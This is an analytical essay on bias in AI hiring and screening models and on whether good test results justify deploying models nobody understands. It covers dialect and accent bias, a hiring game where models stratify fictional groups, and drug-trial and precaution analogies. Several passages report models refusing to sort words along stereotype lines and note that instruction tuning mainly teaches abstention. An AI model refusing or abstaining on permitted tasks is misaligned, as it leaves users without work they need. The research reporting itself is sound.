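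American regulators may investigate a selection process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 80% threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people, respectively. If the classifiers had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. Most applicants did not report their race, so the true number is probably higher.

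Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the difference between overall and per-job recommendation rates with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 70% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, but 50% of White applicants for each. If each group has equal numbers of applicants for the two jobs, both groups have an overall rate of 50%, but the rate for Black applicants to finance jobs is only 0.6 times the rate for White applicants.

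A data artifact is a plausible cause of the racial gaps. Each classifier learned to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. If the staff did not represent everyone who could do the job well, the classifier may have learned how those particular people play games. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on how well anyone did the job. Although pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it, disparities still appeared among real applicants.

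The rejections were also concentrated on the same people. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been 0.418⁴, or 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with 0.02% by the same rough calculation. In a more careful calculation using each position's own rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

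One reason is that an applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days and count towards every application in that time. Some employers also share a classifier. But employers who judged people separately would also tend to agree about weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters and found about as much repeated rejection as chance predicts. The comparison is limited because the fictional applicants in that experiment were designed to be equally appealing, which left few weak ones for employers to agree about.

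When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 classifiers, each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people would have to apply to 25 related positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the classifiers' decisions were independent. Repairing the training data would not remove this effect, because even accurate classifiers will agree if they all use the same measurements.

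*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that repeated rejection by a shared algorithm doesn't increase unemployment, because the same number of people end up without a job if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed. The objection to shared algorithms is stronger if the people shut out come mainly from one group. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found signs of this in language models. Different models had similar biases in multiple-choice hiring questions, and the share of applicants whom all of them would reject ranged from 12.2% in one demographic group to 21.7% in another. In older field experiments with human recruiters, discrimination varied widely between companies.

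### Dialect and accent

A model can react to how people write without knowing their names. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study of this by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English (AAE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models then judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The researchers collected more than half a million judgments, measured how much each model relied on words such as "reliable" and "shady", and found that models can associate the dialects with different stereotypes.

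Earlier research compared only Standard American English with AAE, so it could not distinguish a reaction to race from a reaction to a low-prestige dialect. The two Nigerian varieties help separate these reactions because their speakers mostly share a race and nationality, but one variety has much more prestige.

Orji correctly argues that because the meanings match, any difference in the judgments must come from the dialect, but this leaves two explanations open. A model may have learned a stereotype about the speakers, or it may respond badly to spelling and grammar that were rare in its training data. Pretraining data could cause either, since people often mock these dialects online and filters such as C4's blocklist remove much of what AAE speakers write. A data artifact is therefore plausible, but the study did not trace one and included no human judgments of the same sentences.

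Models that process speech can react to an accent even when the words are identical. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports on a University of Washington study of Google and OpenAI models. Chinese and Nigerian speakers got lower scores than British and American speakers reading the same script.

Other research suggests the effect depends on the task and the model. *VIBE* (2026) tested audio models on recordings of 24 people and found much more accent bias when the models gave advice (an average score of 8.25) than when they reviewed candidates (1.97). The ranking of models was similar on a second collection of recordings. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), the helpfulness gap between the best- and worst-served accents was about four times as large for one model as for another. Answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won 31.6% of direct comparisons, the lowest share of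 any accent. But 88% of comparisons for respectfulness were ties, so someone who checked only for rudeness would have missed most of the problem.

The cause may be that the training data included few recordings of some accents. Such a shortage is a fault in the data but not an artifact, because an artifact would require the data to link an accent with worse ratings or worse answers.

### Stereotypes in a model's reasoning

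Some researchers look for bias in how a model reaches an answer, even when the answer is acceptable. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People usually take longer when the sorting rule conflicts with a common association, for example when they must group women's names with careers and men's names with family. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so Lee and Lai counted the tokens in those steps instead of measuring time.

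In one test, researchers told the model to put men under "career" and women under "family", then asked where "Steve" belonged. They also tested the reverse rule. They ran ten such tests on five models from 2025, with 12,920 questions for each of the three commercial ones. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B showed the same pattern in most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and gender, and its reasoning often named the Implicit Association Test.

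Longer reasoning does not by itself harm anyone. The models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the measure detects any conflict with a common association, fair or unfair. Those associations probably come from the training text, but they are not necessarily artifacts, since people do write more fondly about flowers than about insects.

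Lee and Lai note that the effects for o3-mini, between 0.53 and 1.26 standard deviations in nine of the ten tests, are consistent with past results from people. But they did not give people the same task, and the people in those past studies had to hurry, while the models could reason for as long as they needed.

The refusals are more worrying. Of o3-mini's refusals to sort a word, 85% came under the rule that went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came under the rule that matched it. Nearly all refusals came from the tests about race. Training a model to refuse sensitive requests can therefore work for or against a stereotype, and the number of refusals alone would not show which.

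*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found stereotyped word associations in all ten models tested. Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical tasks, which is some evidence that these hidden associations matter. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations, though *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it sometimes does.

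### Preferences among groups that do not exist

Any of these biases could come from a model's training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, designed an experiment that largely rules out this explanation. The model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional town whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a vacancy and one applicant from each village, recommends one of them, and immediately learns whether that person was a good fit. Each good fit earns a point, and the aim is to earn as many as possible.

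The jobs fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. Every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in any job. The game comes from an earlier psychology experiment by Bai and colleagues, so results for people were already available.

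Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the choices sorted groups into classes of job:

stratification = 2 − average over groups of [−Σ p log₂ p]

Here p is the share of a group's hires in each of the four job classes. The result is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly across the classes and 2 if each group is hired into only one class.

| Who made the choices | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
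| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct answers | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

(Random assignment doesn't score 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, which are rarely spread evenly.)

The score would be 0.84 if every group got 70% of its jobs in one class, 20% in another and 10% in a third. It would be 1.39 if every group got 85% in one class and 15% in another. People sorted the groups far more than chance would, and nearly all the frontier models sorted them much more than people did.

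The bias comes from too little exploration. Suppose the first doctor's job goes to a Tufa and the first janitor's job to a Weki, and both succeed, as nine in ten hires do. A consultant who wants points has no obvious reason to try anyone else. After several rounds, the record contains successful Tufa doctors and successful Weki janitors, but nothing about Weki doctors. An early failure can do even more damage. If the first Reku lawyer fails, the recorded success rate for Reku lawyers stays at zero unless the model hires another one. It may never do so, because it can keep hiring from groups whose first hires succeeded, and only those groups are tested again.

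Any way of choosing earns 36 points on average (40 × 0.9), so a model that completely segregates the town scores as well as one that shares out the jobs evenly.

Results at different odds of success support this explanation. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, most first hires failed, which gave the models a reason to try other groups, and stratification fell. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.31 with step-by-step reasoning, but still 1.23 without it. GPT-4o showed very little stratification at these odds. Its score rose to between 0.60 and 0.82 when the researchers used success rates that GPT-4o had estimated for each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, barely reduced stratification.

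If the models had associated the names with certain jobs from the start, the same pairings would have recurred in every game. A measure of how much the pairings varied between games averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, so most of the preferences formed during play. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered directly, so some of its unusually strong sorting may have come from a fixed habit, such as a response to the sound of the names or to their order in the prompt.

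These groups have no history in the training data, so there was no dataset artifact about them to remove. The bias comes from how the models make decisions, although training presumably shaped that too. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) found a similar effect among AI agents identified only by number. Within a single run, certain agents became strongly associated with certain jobs, but the pattern disappeared when results were averaged over many runs.

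Stratification was stronger in more capable models. Claude Sonnet 4's was more than eight times that of the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and the other model families showed the same trend. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results and so settle on a favourite sooner.

Telling the models to be fair helped only sometimes. A bonus for variety worked much better. The models got one extra point for the first hire from a group in a class of jobs, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Almost every model except Gemini then spread the jobs more evenly than random assignment would. But if the groups differed in their chances of success, perhaps because of unequal schooling, the bonus would lead to fewer successful hires.

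The models also sorted people less when they were given individual details, which real applicants would have. In a version of the game about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education lowered stratification by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.6 when given age and education. Employers also rarely learn straight after each decision whether a hire was good. The effect is therefore probably weaker in ordinary résumé screening than in the game. It is a greater concern for agents that record their past decisions and learn from them. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and nothing in the results suggests that greater capability alone would solve the problem.

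### What developers' bias tests would miss

Developers usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran on a new model. In 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 both included results on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical item mentions an old man and a young man, then asks which of them has trouble using a phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, unless the item includes another sentence that makes the answer clear.

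Wu and colleagues point out that newer and larger models tend to do better on BBQ, the opposite of what they found in the hiring game. One reason may be that BBQ often rewards a model for declining to choose. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, tested 30 models on more than a million prompts and found that instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, mainly makes models abstain. Abstaining is the correct response to an ambiguous question about two strangers, but a hiring assistant has to recommend someone.

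BBQ also consists of separate questions, so it cannot detect a preference that develops over 40 decisions. Its questions describe people in standard written English and would miss a reaction to someone's dialect or accent. Because a system card covers one developer's models, it cannot show whether an applicant rejected by one company's model would do better with another's.

Some of these gaps would take few resources to close. Wu and colleagues played the hiring game 30 times with each model and type of prompt, or 1,200 short decisions in all. Any developer could run a test of that size before a release.

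## Whether good test results can stand in for understanding

Suppose a developer tests a hiring model on names, dialects and long runs of decisions and finds no unfair gap, but nobody can say how the model reaches its recommendations. Some philosophers and doctors think good results are enough, because people already rely on drugs that nobody understands. Others would not deploy the model, at least where a mistake could lose someone a job or harm their health. Most of this debate concerns medicine, where a model usually has one task and a measurable outcome, so the arguments need some adjustment to apply to language models.

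### What "not fully understood" can mean

A model may be called "not fully understood" because nobody knows how it gets from an input to an output, how it would respond to many of the inputs it will receive, or how bad a failure could be.

How large language models work is mostly unknown. Ganguli (2026) writes of AI in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* that "we hardly understand how it works", and Horvitz and West devoted a 2026 editorial in *Science* to keeping AI intelligible. Part of the difficulty is the models' size. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that even someone with the skill to understand a model may be unable to examine it fully because it has too many connections.

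People can know how something behaves without knowing how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure why it works, but they have long experience of its effects. Conversely, anyone can read the blocklist used to filter the C4 web corpus, but it took a study of the results to discover how much text in African American English (AAE) it had removed. The possible harm also depends on how a model is used. A toxicity classifier can do less damage if it only sorts posts for a human moderator than if it deletes them.

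Tests give evidence about behaviour, and a short calculation shows how much. If a model makes no errors in n random trials, the highest error rate p that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without an error, the error rate is probably below 0.1%. But if only 2% of those trials (60) were in AAE, we can conclude only that the error rate for AAE is probably below about 5%. Both estimates assume that the trials are a random sample of the cases the model will handle in use.

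The deployment question that Pezeshkpour and colleagues left open is about how a model behaves. We can learn more about that by testing, even if the mechanism stays unknown.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for relying on results in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with much of it, but in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022) they call its comparison of opaque systems with existing treatments "a powerful line of criticism" of anyone who would reject such systems altogether.

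Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. London thinks they were right to do so because they had good evidence that it worked. He adds that theories about mechanisms have often been a worse guide than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials refuted the theory. A convincing explanation can also make people confident in a treatment that harms them. In a trial of beta-carotene for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took high doses developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not.

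London's other argument is that insisting on explanations can lead to missed cancers. If a group of patients has 1,000 cancers, a model that detects 92% will find 20 more than a simpler one that detects 90%. Choosing the simpler model means missing those 20 in order to follow its reasoning. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is assurance that some other benefit makes up for such losses.

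His standard for good results is demanding, however. He would restrict a system to specific tasks on which researchers have confirmed its accuracy with data from varied settings. He also wants trials before routine use that compare the system with current care and measure patients' health, followed by continued audits. A developer who releases a general-purpose chat model because it scored well on benchmarks has not met that standard.

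### Accuracy in a test and benefit in use

Hatherley and colleagues object that even an accurate diagnostic tool helps a patient only if a doctor acts on its advice, and doctors don't treat a program's advice as they treat their own judgment. Psychologists call the tendency to reject a program's recommendations, even after watching it do well, algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find the program opaque.

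A less accurate tool can therefore lead to better decisions. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases. An opaque tool is right in 95%, but the doctor follows it only half the time. A tool the doctor can understand is right in 90%, and the doctor follows it nine times out of ten. If the doctor is no more likely to follow good advice than bad, the share of correct decisions is

- with the opaque tool, 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%
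- with the understandable tool, 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas of an image, and would then judge those areas themselves. For that purpose, knowing why the tool chose an area may matter more than how often it is right.

This argument assumes that people will rely on an understandable tool when they should and not otherwise. The evidence is mixed. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people usually followed a severely biased system, and Adebayo and colleagues found that common kinds of explanation did not lead users to reject defective models.

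The objection also supports better tests at least as much as it supports understanding. If researchers give a tool to some doctors but not others and then compare the patients' health, the result includes the effects of doctors trusting the tool too little or too much. London calls for such trials. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits to medicine and reject only the rule that accuracy always comes first.

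### Whether an understandable model has to be less accurate

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) defends interpretable models, which designers constrain so that people can follow them, such as a short list of rules. She considers it a myth that these models are necessarily less accurate, especially for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of past arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

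Her main example is the court risk score COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors into account. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if the person is

1. a man aged 18 to 20,
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
3. of any age with more than three.

A complicated score also leaves more room for mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

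Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The first rule is hard to dispute because it applies only when the interpretable model is at least as accurate. But no short list of rules can summarise a document or answer an open-ended question, so most uses of language models have no interpretable alternative. The rule matters more when an organisation uses a language model for something a simple model could do, such as scoring applicants on a few recorded facts.

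A model that is easy to read can also be unfair. The three-rule model treats 19-year-old men differently from 19-year-old women with the same record, but a defendant can see this in the rules and object to it.

### Explanations added afterwards

One compromise is to let the most accurate model make the decisions and add a second program, usually a simpler model that imitates it, to explain its predictions. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues call the benefit of such explanations "fool's gold", because the reasons offered need not be the ones that produced the prediction (quoted in Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars*, 2022). They describe what users get as "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

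Rudin argues that when a second model is used to explain a first, some of its explanations must be wrong. If the second model matched the first perfectly, the first would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the first in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which those are.

An explanation can predict a model's output correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A second model could imitate the score well by using race, and a defendant given that model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that race was the reason for the prediction. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it used its own model to conclude that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's finding about unequal false alarms, which requires only counting errors.

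When a language model is asked for the reasons behind a decision, its answer is another output of the model, and only a separate test can show whether it reflects what led to the decision. It is tempting to trust the answer without that test because it is fluent and anyone can ask for it.

Critics of these explanations disagree about what to do instead. Rudin would replace the black box with an interpretable model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree that interpretable models can be useful, but warn that they are sometimes less accurate and want policymakers to openly acknowledge any loss of accuracy. Error Statistics, a blog on the philosophy of statistics, recommends randomised trials for high-risk uses.

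*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations are useful, though no "silver bullet". The experiments on finding artifacts support a similarly modest role, where an explanation suggests a fault to look for and researchers test whether it is real by editing the input.

### Shortcuts that a test rewards

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that "interpretability should have primacy alongside empiricism". One of their reasons is that a test can contain the same artifact as the training data. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies perfectly, but does it by detecting snow in the background. It would also score perfectly on a test with similar pictures. Rudin describes a network that read X-rays and relied on the word "portable", which appeared in some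 images and identified the type of equipment.

Relying on good test results without understanding a model can be dangerous, as a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have sent away people in serious danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

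London replies that the original model correctly predicted which patients die under current treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs treatment. Whether the link between asthma and survival is an artifact therefore depends on the target distribution D*, since the link holds only for patients who get the usual care. London is right, but someone still has to notice the difference between these two uses. A test on other patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because they had also received the usual care.

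People who trust testing can answer that a picture of a wolf on grass would reveal the first classifier's flaw without anyone looking inside it. Outsiders do find serious faults this way. Yoon and colleagues describe how Obermeyer and others used large, detailed datasets to show that a health insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans each year, was biased against Black people. Yoon and colleagues add that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work much easier.

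That is probably true of an algorithm simple enough to read. It is less clear for a large language model, because existing explanation methods, like tests, are poor at revealing artifacts that nobody already suspects.

Yoon and colleagues also argue that understanding affects who is to blame. They imagine a well-tested model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A doctor who understood the model's faulty reasoning and used it anyway is more responsible than one who had no way of understanding it. The test results are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine who is responsible for the error.

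Courts have struggled with such cases. In one, a woman died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a program had recommended but that were unsafe for her. A court sided with the doctor and the software company, partly because it thought the medical expert knew too little about programming, but an appeal succeeded.

If ignorance reduces blame, hospitals and employers have a reason to prefer tools they cannot understand. To avoid this, people would have to hold hospitals and employers responsible for choosing such a tool as well as for following its advice.

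### How far the comparison with drugs goes

In a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or an alternative, so any large difference in health afterwards is probably due to the drug. They can test a model the same way by randomly choosing which clinics or hiring teams use it, but it is harder to determine what the result would apply to.

A tablet sold next year contains the same compound as the one in the trial, but developers often replace language models. Wood and Rebera note that a system retrained every few weeks or months may be obsolete before anyone has fully reviewed it. This can matter for fairness. The name bias that Gao and colleagues measured changed between model generations, so test results from an older model would have been wrong for a newer one. A developer can keep one version unchanged for a particular customer, but that customer then misses later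 improvements.

The inputs differ too. Doctors prescribe antidepressants mainly to people with depression, and a trial can sample that group. People give a chat model any text they like, including requests that did not exist when the developer designed the tests. Even for a single task, results on résumés in standard English are weak evidence of how the model treats applicants who write in another dialect.

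Harm from models also spreads differently than harm from drugs. If a drug doesn't help a patient, the doctor can try another, but an applicant misjudged by a widely shared screening model may have no alternative. Yoon and colleagues add that some medical models, unlike drugs, make decisions with hardly any human oversight. One is a smartphone app that screens for diabetic eye disease in places with few specialists.

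London could fairly reply that drug evidence has gaps too. Patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, and doctors go beyond the evidence when they account for a patient's age and other illnesses. The comparison with drugs is convincing for a model that stays fixed and performs one task on a known group of people, but it gives little support to releasing a general-purpose model for any use people choose.

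### The human process a model would replace

People who favour deployment often object that critics compare models with an ideal, when the alternative is usually a person whose reasoning is also partly hidden. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote the philosopher John Zerilli and others, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant because of her name may sincerely believe that her experience was the problem.

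If the people making decisions are biased, holding back a fairer model also does harm. In résumé tests, recent models were less likely than large American employers to disadvantage Black applicants. On that measure, banning every model that nobody fully understands would preserve the hiring process that treats those applicants worse.

This is a strong argument against a blanket ban, but it has limits. The results on names do not show how the same models treat dialect, so a model could be fairer than a manager in one respect and less fair in another. A model that beats the current process also may not be the best replacement for it, since an employer could instead give managers clearer criteria or use a simple scoring rule of the kind Rudin recommends.

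Averages can also hide who gains and who loses. Suppose a company's managers wrongly reject 12% of qualified applicants from group A and 8% of those from group B. Two models could replace them:

| | Group A wrongly rejected | Group B wrongly rejected | Average, if the groups are equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Model 1 | 14% | 2% | 8% |
| Model 2 | 6% | 2% | 4% |

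Both models make fewer errors overall than the managers, but Model 1 makes more errors on group A than they did. Model 2 makes fewer errors on both groups, although group A's error rate is now three times group B's, up from one and a half times.

### When nobody knows the odds

Comparisons like this require error rates, which people often don't have for a new technology. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) contrasts a gambler at a roulette table with an explorer entering an unknown jungle. The gambler can calculate every probability, but the explorer can only guess how likely an attack is from known dangers such as tigers and poisonous snakes, and the jungle may also contain dangerous species that nobody has discovered. Hansson says risk analysts have "tuxedo syndrome" when they treat the jungle as if it were a casino.

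A developer who suspects that a language model has dialect bias can estimate the probability of that bias before measuring it, but cannot do the same for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

Even calculated probabilities can mislead. Hansson describes two safety valves, each with a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. Multiplying gives a 1 in 250,000 chance that both will fail, but only if the failures are independent. Poor maintenance or extreme heat could disable both at once. A developer who puts two safety filters on a language model faces the same problem, because both filters may have learned the same mistake from similar data.

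He also points out that experts can be wrong. Suppose a panel estimates the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its analysis is badly mistaken, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a hundred times the panel's estimate, so the possibility of a mistake matters more than the estimate to anyone relying on the panel.

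Faced with such uncertainty, engineers may install sprinklers even when the calculated risk of fire seems too small to justify them. Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, argues that safety margins and multiple barriers handle uncertainty better than probability calculations alone. These measures can limit the harm from a failure even if nobody predicted its cause.

Some people draw a more cautious conclusion from the precautionary principle. A common version is that when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, people should take protective measures without waiting for scientific certainty. Applied strictly to language models, this would mean holding a model back until its developer could show it was safe.

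The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that holding back carries risks too. If a model would catch cancers that doctors miss, keeping it out of hospitals could cost lives. A principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm would then forbid both using the model and withholding it.

This defeats the strict version, but it doesn't show that the two risks are equally uncertain. Hansson proposes four considerations for deciding when to take unknown dangers seriously:

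- **Asymmetry.** Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might not building it, so the possibility gives no reason either way. Releasing a new species of earthworm is much more uncertain than not releasing it.
- **Novelty.** Unknown dangers come mainly from things that people have not tried before.
- **Limits in space and time.** They matter less if the effects are sure to stay local or temporary.
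- **Complex systems.** They matter more if the action could upset a system, such as an ecosystem, that might not recover.

By these standards, a model that helps doctors read scans in one hospital gives limited reason to worry about unknown dangers, since the hospital can stop using it. A general-purpose model that spreads quickly through hiring, moderation and education is more like the earthworm, because it is new, its effects have no clear boundary, and people may come to depend on it before they discover its faults.

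Hansson also warns against too much caution. In 1969, *Nature* published a letter warning that a substance called polywater might convert all the water on Earth into more of itself and destroy life. Researchers soon found that polywater did not exist, which they might never have learned if they had heeded the warning. Refusing every use of a model would similarly prevent people from learning how it behaves outside a laboratory.

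### The person who bears the errors

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its size. Hansson observes that exposing someone else to danger to make a fortune is different from exposing oneself to equal danger. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. A patient who agrees to take a new drug usually belongs to all three groups, while a person whose harmless post a classifier deletes may belong only to the group exposed to the risk.

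Douglas and colleagues argue that people with no say in such a decision are at risk of domination by those who make it. Exposing people to this risk can be wrong even if no harm results, much as reckless driving is wrong even if the driver hits nobody.

Rudin adds that sellers of black boxes have little reason to be careful, because they profit from a complicated secret model without necessarily facing consequences for its errors. A prisoner could serve extra years because of a typing mistake in a risk score while the company that sold the score loses nothing. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used a private company's model that rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerous, and the error harmed people who went outside.

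A defender of deployment can reply that no society could function if every risk required everyone's permission. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. But most pedestrians also benefit from road transport, and an injured one can seek compensation. This suggests that people exposed to a risk without their consent should either benefit overall or have some say and a remedy when things go wrong. Model 2 in the hiring example meets the first of these conditions, since both groups do better than before. Model 1 does not, and group A could fairly complain that its members lose out so that others can gain.

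Informed consent requires knowing something's effects, but not necessarily its mechanism. A patient can consent to lithium because a doctor can describe its known effects, even though the mechanism is uncertain. If nobody has worked out how a model behaves, nobody can tell the people exposed to it what they would be agreeing to.

### Judgment in place of understanding

Wood and Rebera argue that good judgment can sometimes justify using a system that nobody understands. They write mainly about the military but think the argument applies elsewhere. Their default is not to deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves on the alternatives.

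They treat judgment as a limited resource that tired or overloaded people run out of. For example, a commander might be able to handle the present threats but expect to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If no colleague or predictable system can take over some of the work, she may hand a narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system. She must know her own limits and have at least a minimal grasp of how the system works and what mistakes it might make. Without that knowledge, she should not use the system, and if she is unfit to decide, her superiors should take the decision away from her.

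Wood and Rebera compare this practical knowledge to an animal handler's. A good handler cannot explain how an animal's brain works but notices small signs of what the animal is about to do. The comparison is plausible and supports the view that people can learn a system's behaviour without knowing its mechanism. But Wood and Rebera offer no experiments showing that operators of opaque systems acquire this skill, and an update could change a system's behaviour just as an operator was getting used to it.

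The skill would also be least useful for detecting unfair bias. A moderator who reviewed flagged tweets one at a time could not reliably notice the dialect gap that Sap and colleagues found in their classifier. The gap appears only when someone compares error rates across groups, and that requires counting the harmless tweets that the classifier did not flag as well as those it did. Wood and Rebera present judgment as one layer of protection among several, each with gaps that the others may cover.

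## Deploying within limits: the calculation, the law and current practice

A developer who cannot rule out unfair bias by testing can release a model to a few people, compare how it treats different groups, and expand access only if the results are good. On this view, deployment is an experiment on society, and the developer should keep it small, monitored and reversible. Whether a limited release is better than holding the model back depends mainly on how likely the developer is to notice a fault while the model still affects few people.

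### Deployment as an experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have used it too little to judge its risks and benefits from experience. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display, was experimental, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. People have run nuclear power stations for decades, but nobody has experience of storing nuclear waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, a language model that millions of people have used to summarise documents can still be experimental when a landlord first uses it to choose tenants.

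Such technologies pose a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too heavily to change it. An employer who has used a screening model for a month can easily go back to human recruiters, but after five years the recruiters may have left.

Van de Poel supports efforts to get better at predicting harm before release, but thinks that surprises will remain and that prediction can draw attention to dangers that are dramatic but unlikely. His example is "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume everything on the planet. The alternative, which he traces to thinkers such as Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom, is to introduce a technology gradually in a limited part of society, monitor its effects and use the findings to improve it.

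Medical researchers also experiment on people under uncertainty, and they ask each person for informed consent. Van de Poel argues that this rule does not work for most technologies. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much others stood to gain. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger had suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would bring back the veto problem, and he doubts that a majority decision would count as informed consent.

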